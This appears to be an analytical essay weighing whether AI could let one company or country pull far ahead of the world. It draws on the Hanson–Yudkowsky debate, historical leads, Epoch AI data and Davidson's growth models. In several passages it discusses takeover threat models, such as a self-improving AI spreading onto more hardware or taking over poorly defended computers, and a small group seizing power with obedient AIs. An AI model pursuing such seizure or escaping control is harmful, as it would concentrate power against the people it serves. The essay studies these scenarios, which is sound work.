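A jump in capability lets somebody suddenly do one thing much better, such as release energy from a kilogram of explosive. A shift in power gives one group control over what others do or own. A rise in the growth rate means that output or population starts to increase faster and keeps doing so. The atomic bomb was an enormous jump in capability and a moderate shift in power, with no visible effect on growth. The Spanish conquests began with a much smaller advantage in capability but produced an enormous shift in power, and their effect on growth was brief.

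The arithmetic shows why a small group might prefer conquest. Let *s* be the group's share of world output *W*, and let *T* be the amount of yearly output that it takes over from others during a year. If the group's own economy grows at *gL* and everyone else's at *gR*, its share changes each year by about

*s* × (1 − *s*) × (*gL* − *gR*) + *T* / *W*.

The first term, the gain from faster growth, is tiny when *s* is tiny. A group with 0.1% of world output that grows ten percentage points a year faster than everyone else gains only 0.01 percentage points of share in its first year. If it instead takes over a country with 1% of world output, it gains one percentage point, a hundred times as much. Each conquest can also make the next one easier for a time. Soon after Tenochtitlan fell, Cortés sent armies made up largely of local soldiers against neighbouring states. But a conqueror eventually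 runs out of countries to take, and it may damage what it takes, as the Spaniards did.

Hanson's historical evidence concerns growth, but his conclusion about AI projects is partly about power. Faster growth is one way to become stronger. Cortés did it by seizing what others had, and no one could have foreseen that from a record of growth rates. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario already included some seizure, since his AI might take over badly defended computers. Cortés is not a full counterexample to Hanson, though, because neither he nor Spain ever became stronger than the rest of the world combined.

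Many fears about AI concern this kind of power. A paper by OpenAI on AI and security describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast. After ten years at that rate, the technology would have advanced as much as it would have in a century at the old rate. A country that could suddenly find its rivals' submarines might threaten the nuclear weapons they carry, even if its economy grew no faster than anyone else's.

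Such an advantage also might not bring control. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two security researchers point out that the United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still lost. They add that a leader planning to destroy a rival's whole nuclear force would have to rely on a system that nobody could fully test in advance, and that the rival could retaliate with any surviving weapons.

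## Artificial intelligence up to late 2026: how far ahead the leaders are

The leading AI developers are months ahead of their followers, and so far the followers have not fallen further behind. The best evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on dozens of tests into one score. It is produced by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150.

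### How long leads last

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest stay, at just over three months.

These figures are for models rather than companies. A model's lead ends even when its own developer replaces it, so one company could stay ahead through several changes. A developer may also have a better model that it hasn't released, so private leads can be longer than public ones, and they can matter. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and selected partners were using it before the public release. Epoch found that 21 notable organisations disclosed about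 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The organisations may also have been searching harder by then, but the timing suggests that the model found many of the vulnerabilities.

A second measure is the gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was three months.

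Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, in data that run to at least December 2025. But this lag doesn't measure how quickly each country's firms adopt the models, and Ding argues that for earlier technologies, the speed of adoption mattered more than who invented them.

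Expressing these leads in doublings requires a doubling time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, doubling about every six months. It also cites an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.5 times a year. Multiplying the two annual rates gives tenfold growth a year and a doubling time of about three and a half months.

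| Lead | Length | Doublings of computing power | Doublings including better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median model at the top, 2024–26 | 7 weeks | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| o1 at the top | 3 months | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Closed over open models, 2026 | 4 months | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| United States over China, average since 2023 | 7 months | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4 at the top, 2023–24 | 1 year | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| United States over China, largest | 14 months | 2.4 | 3.9 |

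Around 1900, Germany trailed Britain by one to one and a half doublings of output, or several decades. America's average lead over China in AI is about the same number of doublings, but it amounts to seven months. These, however, are doublings of what goes into training a model, and doubling that doesn't make a company or a country twice as rich.

### Did only the leaders speed up?

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced faster since April 2024, with the best score on the index rising by about 15 points a year, up from about 8 before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. The earlier rate is less reliable, because Epoch warns that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain.

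The lags show whether the followers accelerated too. If the leader improves at a rate *gL* and the follower at *gF*, the lag between them grows each month by

1 − *gF* / *gL* months.

If closed models had sped up from 8 to 15 points a year while open models stayed at 8, the lag would have grown by nearly half a month every month, or almost ten months between April 2024 and January 2026. The whole lag has averaged only four months since January 2026, so open models must have sped up too. Some may have done so by learning from the closed models' published methods and outputs, the kind of copying Hanson's argument relies on.

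The rise in the lag from three months to four is probably too small to mean much. If it were a real trend, it would imply that closed models are improving about 17% faster than open ones. The 8-point gap is more surprising, since four months of progress at 15 points a year would produce a gap of only 5 points. Either the frontier was rising faster than that in early 2026, or it rose in large jumps. A jump opens the whole gap in points at once, while the lag in months starts from zero.

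On the four measurements, the leaders' excess growth rate is close to zero, judging by the evidence from open models, and their leads last from weeks to about a year. Their share of the world is tiny. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so a developer with annual sales of $100 billion would account for less than 0.1% of it, and even that overstates its share, because sales include the value of what the company buys from others. The largest share is equally small so far, as no company of any kind produces 1% of world output.

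### AlphaGo Zero

Leads have been short so far, but a single large discovery could still create a long one. In October 2017 Google's laboratory DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions had used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, while AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and learned without human games. It played against itself, looked ahead from each position to find better moves than the network had first suggested, and adjusted the network to make its next suggestions closer to those moves. After three days of training, it played at a superhuman level.

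Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson, an AI would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts developed by different companies. AlphaGo Zero used none of the centuries of human knowledge about Go, yet it played better than its predecessors and had a simpler design. He thought that if nobody else could build one, the reason was either Google's special chips or DeepMind's own expertise. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them, without any AI improving itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't predicted this and would have lost money betting against it.

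Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that one large advance in AI shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how such advances are distributed, just as one large earthquake shouldn't much change estimates for earthquakes. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he agreed that AlphaGo was a lump, meaning a bigger advance than would occur if every team made steady and equal progress. But he thought it was in line with the lumps of the previous seventy years of computing. He expects general intelligence to need many tools that are each good for only some tasks, so one more excellent tool wouldn't be enough.

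The earthquake comparison works only if one already knows the distribution, and the patent data leave it quite uncertain. Suppose that advances follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of either 1.2 or 0.7, and that AlphaGo Zero was a thousand times as large as the smallest advance. The probability that a randomly chosen advance would be at least that large is 0.025% with an exponent of 1.2 and 0.8% with 0.7, so seeing one would favour 0.7, the heavier tail, by about 32 to 1. But AlphaGo Zero was not a random choice, because people were discussing it as one of the most striking results in the field. The largest of a thousand advances would be at least that large 22% of the time with an exponent of 1.2 and almost always with 0.7, which favours the heavier tail by only 4.5 to 1.

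That is more than Hanson allows and much less than Yudkowsky needs. The thousandfold figure is also invented, because there is no agreed way to convert strength at Go into the kind of value that patents measure. Unlike most paid work, Go has fixed rules, and a program can easily play itself millions of times.

### Two large steps in language models

Language models are a better test, since they can do many kinds of work. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much computing power each of the main improvements saved by training small models with and without it, then comparing how much each model needed to predict text equally accurately. Most improvements saved less than half the computing power. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient as in their baseline, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

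Unlike the others, two changes saved more computing as models got bigger. The first was the Transformer, a network design from 2017 that compares all the words in a passage with one another. It replaced the LSTM, which reads them in order. In the experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The second was a better rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and the amount of training text.

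Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 times at the scale of 2023's models. An early form of the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352 and the budgeting rule for a factor of 3.7. Together these two steps make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

If the estimate is right, it strongly supports the view that AI progress is lumpy. But it extrapolates a very long way from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It also leaves out better training data and better ways of splitting text into pieces, because the published estimates for them are very uncertain. Including both at the paper's values, up to 3 and 1.68 times, would lower the two big steps' share of the progress to about 74%.

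Yet the larger step, the Transformer, did not give its inventors a lasting lead. Google's researchers published it in 2017, and by 2023 OpenAI had the best model built on it. The gain from the Transformer grew over several years as developers bought more computing power. Similarly, Britain got little growth from Watt's engine until long after he had patented it.

Advances of this kind may favour large developers over inventors. If a published design saves more computing at larger scales, it most benefits whoever can afford the most computing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with the most computing power more than smaller ones. Small followers could then fall behind even when the science is openly published, and they would need chips and electricity rather than better information to catch up.

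Progress can also be concentrated because one system does many jobs. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) discusses the engineer Eric Drexler's expectation that advanced AI would consist of many narrow services, often from separate firms. Critics such as the AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that one system trained for everything would probably outperform such a collection. Hanson compares this to the old prediction that capitalism would end with a few giant firms running everything. Most scholars now reject that prediction because making everything inside one firm is usually inefficient. The critics have so far been more accurate about system design, since a single language model now translates, writes programs and answers questions. But several developers have built such models, so breadth alone hasn't produced a monopoly.

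### The citation test

In 2018 Hanson wrote that he could change his mind if citations to recent machine-learning papers, rescaled by the average for their field and year, turned out to be much more unequal than those in other fields. He expected little difference. Nobody appears to have published that exact comparison, but three studies come close.

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million computer science papers. They measured inequality in citations with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and close to 1 if a single paper has nearly all of them. The coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 after 2017, then fell slightly. If citation counts are roughly lognormal, the share held by the most cited 1% of papers rose from about 13% to 19%. That is a noticeable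 rise but hardly a new kind of distribution, since the top 1% of the electronics patents discussed earlier held 42% of the value.

Dividing every count by the same average doesn't change the coefficient, so Hanson's rescaling would make no difference here. The study lacks the same figure for other sciences.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, ranked 106,622 papers from leading AI conferences by citations and estimated how steeply the counts fall from one rank to the next. The fall was steepest in machine learning, with an average exponent of about 1.2 (the paper prints 1,200), and gentlest in research on the web and search engines, at about 0.9. The machine learning figure is not a reliable guide to the Pareto tail, because Li and colleagues fitted one line to all the papers instead of only the most cited. If it were, the tail exponent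 would be 1 / 1.2, or 0.83, and these citations would be as unequal as patent values. The paper also does not compare AI with any other science.

The third study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), does compare disciplines. In every field examined, it finds that citations are more unequal among AI papers than among other papers, with the top fifth of AI papers receiving about 80% of all citations to AI papers. But these seem to be papers that use AI in other sciences, such as biology, so the result is only weak evidence about advances in AI itself.

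Together, the studies are slight evidence against Hanson's prediction, but researchers crowding into the same topics could also explain the results. Lu and colleagues found that attention in computer science narrowed sharply after 2017, and that 54% of researchers' moves between its subfields ended in AI. When many newcomers work on the same few topics, they cite the same few papers, which would raise citation inequality even if discoveries had stayed the same size.

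Lu and colleagues also conclude that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas the next one would need. They counted every noun that appears regularly in abstracts as an idea, and found that the share of new ones rose after the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 and after the Transformer in 2017, but fell back each time. If they are right, a large step in AI tends to produce a burst of progress instead of permanently faster growth. But nouns are a crude measure of ideas, and the capabilities index rose faster in the years when the share of new nouns was falling.

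### When AI does the research

Yudkowsky's loop requires the AI to speed up the work of improving AI, and to do so mainly for its owner. A large discovery alone is not enough.

A laboratory's statement about how much of its research AI does would be hard to check and wouldn't directly measure speed. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of the work instantly and people do the rest at the same speed as before. Research then goes 1 / (1 − *f*) times as fast. It would be a third faster if AI did a quarter of the work, and twice as fast if AI did half. These are upper limits, because people have to check the AI's work and experiments take time to run.

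Rivals also have AI, and theirs is only a few months behind the leader's. If the leader automates 50% of its research and a follower 45%, the leader works 2 times as fast as before and the follower 1.8 times. By the formula for the lag, the leader gains about one month a year. If they automate 90% and 85%, also a difference of five percentage points, the leader gains four months a year, and each month contains far more progress. Small leads in AI could therefore matter little for a long time and then a great deal, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on today's stable lags.

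### Signs of a local acceleration

The lag between the leader and its rivals is the best thing to watch, because it responds to a difference in growth rates long before anyone's share of the world economy does. But the gap between American and Chinese models has varied by ten months since 2023, and a leader that improves 10% faster than everyone else adds only about one month to its lead each year. A modest local acceleration could therefore go unnoticed for several years. A leader improving twice as fast as its rivals would add six months a year, which should be visible within a year or two.

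Evidence of a local acceleration would be more convincing if one developer held the top of the index through many releases while all its rivals fell further behind. If every developer speeds up together, as happened after April 2024, the acceleration is not local, however fast it is. If open models fall behind but several closed developers stay level with each other, the likely cause is the cost of computing or greater secrecy, since a runaway AI at one company would leave the other closed developers behind too.

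All of these signs depend on tests of models that outsiders can use. A laboratory whose AI was rapidly improving itself might prefer to keep it private, and the public index would then show no improvement from that laboratory. To detect such progress, outsiders would need to test unreleased models or look for indirect traces, such as the jump in disclosed vulnerabilities in June 2026. Sales would be a late sign, because a company with 0.1% of world output that grew fifty percentage points a year faster than everyone else would still need almost six years to reach 1%.

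## Comparing the cases: how long leads last and how innovations spread

Danish foragers trailed the farmers to their south by over a thousand years, Germany trailed Britain by 35 to 50 years, and the best open AI models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Growth has sped up almost as much as these lags have shortened, so in each case whatever was growing for the leader doubled roughly one to one and a half times during the lag.

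### The cases side by side

An asterisk marks a guess, or an estimate that depends heavily on one model. The other entries are reasonably firm.

| Case | Starting share | Excess growth, points a year | Length of lead | Largest share | Lead in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and other great apes | 1%* | 0.0003* | 2 million years so far | over 99.9% | 9* |
| Modern humans and Neanderthals, France and northern Spain | unknown | 0.3–0.7* | 1,400–2,900 years* | 100% | no follower survived |
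| Migrant farmers and foragers, Europe | 13% of a region on arrival* | 0.4–1.2* | 3,000 years | under a fifth of the world* | 1.8–3.3* |
| Britain, total output | 2.9%* | 1.2 | 170 years | 9% | 1–1.5 over Germany, 3 or more over much of Asia |
| Britain, manufacturing | 1.9%* | 2.9* | 130 years | 23% | as above |
| United States, total output from 1820 | under 2% | 2.3 | 130 years | 27% | began as a follower |
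| Spain after the conquests | 2%* | 0.3* | a century* | 2%* | – |
| Leading AI developers | under 0.1% | near zero | weeks to a year | under 0.1% | 1–2* |

Only the two human cases end with the leading group holding more than half of the total, and nobody disputes those outcomes. Most of the guesses are about a group's starting size, which hardly affects the conclusion. Britain, for example, peaked at about 9% of world output, whether its share in 1700 was 2% or 4%.

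The last column is harder to compare across cases, because it counts doublings of people for farmers, of output for countries and of training inputs for AI. A lead that lasts many doublings may have little effect on growth, depending on which quantity is doubling. America's stockpile doubled nearly five times during its four-year nuclear monopoly, but the monopoly did not make its economy grow faster.

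The figures in the column also depend on the choice of follower. Germany was close to Britain and much like it, but Britain's lead over Bengal, measured in doublings, was at least as long as the lead of Europe's first farmers over its last foragers.

### Were the gains more equal each time?

Hanson claims that the three great events spread their gains more and more equally. The record fits this claim if equality is measured by the first group's peak share of the world, which was largest for early humans, smaller for the farmers who filled Europe, and smallest for industrial Britain. But three events would fall in this order by chance one time in six, so the trend alone is weak evidence. A species boundary also explains much of early humans' large share, and without that case there are only two events to compare.

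Measured by income, however, later events were less equal. Farming raised the number of people far more than it raised anyone's standard of living, while industry opened large gaps between people alive at the same time, such as those in Western Europe and South Asia. The Neanderthals did not survive as a separate population, so a measure of inequality among survivors would absurdly count their disappearance as no inequality. Hanson is therefore right if he means that the losers of later events were more likely to survive, but not if he means that the survivors were more equal.

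*Outside View of Singularity* gives three reasons why first movers gained less each time. One is that a doubling now spans fewer generations. Suppose a lineage has 0.1% more surviving children per generation than its rivals, with generations of 28 years. Over one doubling of the hunting era, about 8,200 generations, its numbers relative to theirs would grow about 3,700-fold. One farming doubling lasts 32 generations, enough for a gain of 3%, and one industrial doubling lasts about half a generation.

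Hanson adds that this reason is sensitive to generation times, and for AI it might well reverse. If a program could copy itself in an hour while the economy doubled every two weeks, each doubling would span 336 generations, and the same 0.1% would compound to 40%. New copies need chips to run on, though, so real generations would probably be longer.

His second reason is that groups have become better at sharing information. If nobody can copy an insight, it spreads only when the people who have it displace those who don't. His third reason is that groups that depend on one another find it harder to displace each other. He expects both trends to continue, so he predicts only moderate inequality in the next transition. A commenter on the post objected that farms and machines are easy to take apart and imitate, while a company can keep an AI's code on its own server.

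Later in 2008 Hanson listed about fifteen things that determine how far the best competitor outdoes the rest. In their published debate, he and Yudkowsky agreed on nearly all of them. Leads are larger if early wins bring resources for later ones, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. They are smaller if competitors leak information, follow common standards or need each other's products. Hanson attributed the smaller leads in farming and industry mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky added how differently the competitors are built and how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought these two, together with the advantage from earlier wins, explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson couldn't see why an AI would get more advantage from earlier wins than a team of people making tools.

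The historical cases only partly support the information story. Foreign spinners copied Arkwright's water frame within about two decades, far faster than Danish foragers took up farming. But the Danes presumably understood what their farming neighbours were doing, and Germany was still decades behind Britain long after its first cotton mill opened. In both cases, people had the knowledge long before it was worth using, or before they could use it on a large scale.

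Leads might also be short without any copying. Hanson suggests in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that a new growth mode starts when the previous one reaches a certain scale. If so, several places should be nearly ready at once, as the many separate origins of farming suggest, and others should usually start soon after the first.

Those who fail to join, however, fall behind quickly. Hanson points out in IEEE Spectrum that each switch took much less time than the old economy needed to double. Farming replaced hunting within a few thousand years, a small fraction of the time the hunting economy took to double. By the same pattern, a switch away from industry would take less than fifteen years, and a country that kept its industrial economy would not double its output before the switch ended.

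### Earlier arrival, uneven use

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied how quickly 15 technologies spread across 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the delay was shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Hobijn estimate that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries.

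This is the best evidence for Hanson's explanation, because it covers many inventions and shows the lag shrinking. But a technology can arrive in a country without many people using it, since a country with only ten tractors still counts as having adopted the tractor.

Comin and Martí Mestieri separated arrival from use in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018). In simplified form, the amount of a technology in use per person in a country is

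use = *a* × *f*(*t* − *D*),

where *D* is the adoption lag, *f* is the usual path of growth after adoption and *a* is how intensively the country ends up using the technology. A larger *D* delays the whole curve, and a smaller *a* lowers it permanently. They found that rich and poor countries have converged in *D* since the nineteenth century but diverged in *a*. In their model, the two changes together account for 80% of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820.

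Gaps between countries can widen even while adoption lags shrink. Suppose, as an invented example, that the use of each technology grows by 2% a year. A country that adopts one technology 60 years after the leader, but then uses it just as intensively, has about 30% of the leader's level of use. If it adopts a later technology after only 15 years, but uses it a quarter as intensively, it has less than 19% of the leader's level.

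Causation may partly run the other way, since poor people buy fewer machines of every kind. Still, the distinction matters a great deal for AI. Anyone with an internet connection can use a new public model almost at once, so *D* is often close to zero. But how much a country gains from the model depends on chips, electricity and firms able to reorganise around it, so followers could have excellent access to AI and still fall behind.

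### Knowledge that does not cross borders

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argues that no country has left the others far behind because knowledge spreads between countries. If knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the country that knows most should pull further and further ahead unless others can learn what it knows. When he wrote, China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees could not import human genes, so they kept falling further behind.

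Yudkowsky accepts Hanson's account of why countries stay fairly level, but denies that it applies to an AI improving itself. He describes two extreme scenarios. In the local scenario, the few leading projects publish little, and their AIs are too different to use each other's improvements. One project finds an algorithm that makes self-improvement self-sustaining, and its AI can spread onto more and more hardware without splitting into separate agents with their own goals. In the global scenario, many AIs are similar enough to trade improvements. Selling an innovation to thousands of other AIs pays better than keeping it, and those that fall behind catch up cheaply, as China did.

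Yudkowsky leans towards the local scenario, mainly because he expects very large returns from an AI's investment in its own mind. If some trick produced superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, he writes, no rival would find it in those five seconds, and its owner would have no reason to sell it. He doesn't consider that example plausible, but uses it to argue that sufficiently fast growth can override everything else. He was somewhat moved by Hanson's arguments and by open-source chess programs, which had improved faster because their makers shared algorithms. He also thought the outcome might be close enough for policy to decide it.

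AI in 2026 looks more like the global scenario in several respects. Leading language models are mostly based on one published design, the Transformer, and open models have stayed within months of closed ones. The main exception is that closed developers keep their models and many of their methods secret. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was describing what happens once an AI's self-improvement becomes self-sustaining.

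Even his global scenario may leave out most of humanity, because human brains could not take in the improvements that AIs traded with one another. He compares people in that situation to poor countries whose laws keep out foreign capital. Growth could then spread widely among machines while people who own none of them gain little.

### What a four-month lag is worth

Yudkowsky writes that a lead of seven days could grow into a technological gulf, but this depends on how fast capability doubles. If it doubled sixty times in a week, the leader would be about a billion billion times as capable as a rival seven days behind, but if the sixty doublings took two years, the leader would be only one and a half times as capable. At that slower pace, the four-month lag between closed and open models would amount to ten doublings, or a factor of about a thousand.

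The next table applies the same four-month delay to a range of growth rates. The last two columns give the share a leader would reach if everyone else started growing four months later and then matched its rate.

| Leader's doubling time | Doublings in four months | Factor gained | Share, from 10% | Share, from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.02 | 1.016 | 10.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 year | 0.33 | 1.26 | 12% | 0.13% |
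| 4 months | 1 | 2 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 1 month | 4 | 16 | 64% | 1.6% |
| 2 weeks | 8.7 | 415 | 98% | 29% |

A four-month lead is worth less than 2% of output at the world economy's current growth rate. If output doubled every month, the same lead would take a country from a tenth of world output to nearly two-thirds. A lag that stays the same length is therefore reassuring only if growth doesn't speed up.

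The table assumes a constant lag of four months, but if faster growth also speeds up copying, the lag could shrink in proportion to the doubling time. The leader's advantage would then stay near a factor of two at any growth rate. Historical evidence weakly supports this, since lags fell from millennia to decades while leads, measured in doublings, changed little. But people did all of that copying at speeds they could manage, and nobody knows how long copying a factory would take in an economy that doubles every month.

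### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought asks whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone. He offers tentative conclusions about a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do both the mental and the physical work people do now. Output could then be invested in more machine workers, which would produce more output to invest. He argues that this would make growth faster and faster, though he notes that most economists expect no large acceleration.

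In his simplest model each country's output follows

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*),

which makes its growth rate at any moment equal to *k* × *Y*. An economy twice as large therefore grows twice as fast. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 1, growing at 10% a year, and the follower with 0.5, growing at 5%. After five years the leader has 2 and the follower 0.67, a ratio of three. After nine years the ratio is 11, and a little before the end of the tenth it passes 100.

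The formula gives the leader infinite output in year ten, which is impossible, so growth must slow at some point. Until then, the ratio between the two has a simple form:

leader / follower = 1 + lag / time left,

where the time left runs to the leader's impossible moment and the lag is how much later the follower would reach its own. In the example the lag is always ten years. It never lengthens, but the leader's doubling time keeps falling, so the same ten years contain more and more doublings.

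Whether one country ends up with most of the world's output then depends on how fast growth becomes before it meets its limits. Davidson says output would have to double at least every couple of years for this to happen. He finds it plausible that machines and infrastructure could double within weeks at the limits of technology.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Free trade undermines the simple model, because growth then depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it.

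He thinks America might reach that point, and cites a supposed eightfold rise in Britain's share during industrialisation. Multiplying the ratio of American to other output by eight gives America a share of about 73%, close to the 70% he mentions. With the threefold rise that Maddison's figures support, America's share would be exactly half. A bloc is more likely to succeed, because the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

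A bloc with a bare majority of world output would also take a long time to pull far ahead. In Davidson's model, a bloc with 51% of world output that started out growing at 10% a year would be only five months ahead of the rest of the world. Its output would not be twice the rest of the world's until it was doubling about every two and a half months.

Another problem is that no country makes everything it needs. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows to make them itself. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, which would still leave the leader with a majority of world output. The leader could threaten to end trade to get favourable terms, or withdraw from trade gradually.

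He argues that the loss would be brief if growth were fast enough. Losing two-thirds of output sets an economy back by about 1.6 doublings. Recovery would take 24 years if output doubled every fifteen years, and no government would survive that. It would take seven weeks if output doubled every month. The argument is sound if the economy can still double every month while rebuilding its supply of chips, but rapid growth would depend on those chips.

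### Copying

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that rivals can copy the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States during the twentieth century by adopting methods that already existed. He thinks OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of its performance. Selling a product also helps rivals, who can train on a model's outputs or take a robot apart to see how it works.

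Trade would make the problem worse. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, and AI is most valuable in combination with them. So American companies would compete to sell German manufacturers AI that could help them build better robots, and those robots would be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to ban some of its companies' most profitable sales.

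So Davidson thinks a country could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. He sees two likely ways this could happen. A small group might seize power and use obedient AIs to run the government and the economy. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing restrictions on AI chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

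Kokotajlo disagreed, arguing that secrecy would become much easier once AIs did the research. No human researchers would know the important secrets, and a foreign government can't place a human spy in a laboratory staffed by AIs. He also argued that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If copying a product takes two years and the leader is progressing a hundred times faster than usual, the leader will have made 200 years of ordinary progress by the time the copy is ready.

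Davidson answered that followers would have AI too. If theirs also made copying a hundred times faster, copying that once took two years would take about a week. He doubted that spies and hackers had ever mattered as much as sales and publications. But he conceded that, if AI improved fast enough, followers with AI six months out of date might copy too slowly to keep up. In his view, they would have a chance to catch up later, once software progress slowed and everyone had similar AI, provided that building the new industry still took years. Kokotajlo expects the industrial growth to come too soon for that.

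Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about the lag in the table above. Kokotajlo thinks it would stay at several months while the doubling time falls sharply, and Davidson thinks it would shrink too, at least partly. Current evidence can't settle this, because open models have so far kept pace in a period when people did most of the research on both open and closed models.

### Precedents and space

Davidson also considers whether members' fear of being left behind later might hold a bloc back. If 51 of a hundred equal partners broke away and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might prefer that nobody start. He doubts this fear would stop a single country, whose government can prevent a breakaway, or a bloc that shares an ideology.

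A temporary lead could also become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country with a temporary lead in technology might claim most of the rest. If countries claimed energy in space in proportion to their output, they would lock in their shares at that moment. If whoever got there first could keep everything, a country with 60% of world output might end up with over 90% of the resources. This gain would come from seizing resources, much as European settlers gained from land in North America, and it would last even if the country stopped growing faster than others.

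### A single company

Davidson thinks a company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, though he finds the idea surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by being the first to automate its research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. Before rivals caught up, it would have to acquire more factories, machines and other physical capital than everyone else combined. It would also have to keep its own government from intervening. But it could refuse sales that would help others copy it, which is harder for a country to do.

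The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. Davidson generously assumes that the company obtains $1 trillion of it, nine months before its monopoly ends. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in that time. He thinks this is unlikely, because he expects physical capital to double only about once a year soon after AGI arrives. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to about $1.7 trillion in nine months, less than half a per cent of the world's stock.

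He later revised the estimate upward. He now thinks the right starting point is after AI has finished a burst of rapid improvement in its own software, when it would be much better at designing machines that build more machines.

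## What the record implies for the probability of a local acceleration

Davidson judges whether a company or country could outgrow the world by working out how it would have to do so. A forecaster can instead count how often similar things have happened. *Inside vs. outside view* calls the first approach the inside view and the second the outside view, or reference class forecasting. Hanson's argument from history takes the outside view, and its conclusion depends mostly on the choice of past cases.

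### Laplace's rule

Suppose a forecaster knows of *n* past accelerations, *s* of which were local. Suppose also that, before looking at any of them, the forecaster thought every possible long-run frequency of local cases equally likely. The chance that the next acceleration is local is then

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

This is Laplace's rule, which amounts to adding two imaginary cases, one local and one not, to the real ones. With three accelerations, the probability of a local acceleration is 20% if none was local, 40% if human origins count as local, and 60% if industrialisation counts too. These figures depend on which accelerations are on the list.

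| Reference class | Cases | Local | Chance that the next is local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, farming, industry | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| The same, counting human origins as local | 3 | 1 | 40% |
| The same, counting industrialisation too | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Farming and industry only | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Origin of life, origin of human minds | 2 | 2 | 75% |
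| US patents, 1926–2019 | 2.8 million | 0 | one in 2.8 million |

The class of farming and industry leaves out human origins because a better brain could not cross a species boundary. The class of four is Hanson's 2008 list, which also included the appearance of animal brains. Brains spread only by inheritance, so that case was presumably local as well. Yudkowsky prefers the origins of life and of human minds as precedents. Excluding the patents, the estimated probability of a local acceleration ranges from 20% to 75%, though people largely agree on what happened in each case.

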